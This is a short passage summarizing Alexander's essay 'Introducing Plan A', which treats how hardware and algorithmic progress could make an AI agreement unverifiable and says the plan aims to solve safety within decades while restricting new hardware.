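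Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* accepts that progress in chips and algorithms could eventually make the agreement impossible to verify, because anyone might train a dangerous model on a few scattered academic supercomputers. It favors some easy measures to delay this but warns that stopping progress entirely could require interventions that seem authoritarian or a general economic slowdown. Plan A is therefore meant to solve the safety problem within a few decades, before ordinary hardware becomes powerful enough to train dangerous models. A retirement program meant to last longer than that would have to keep restricting new hardware.
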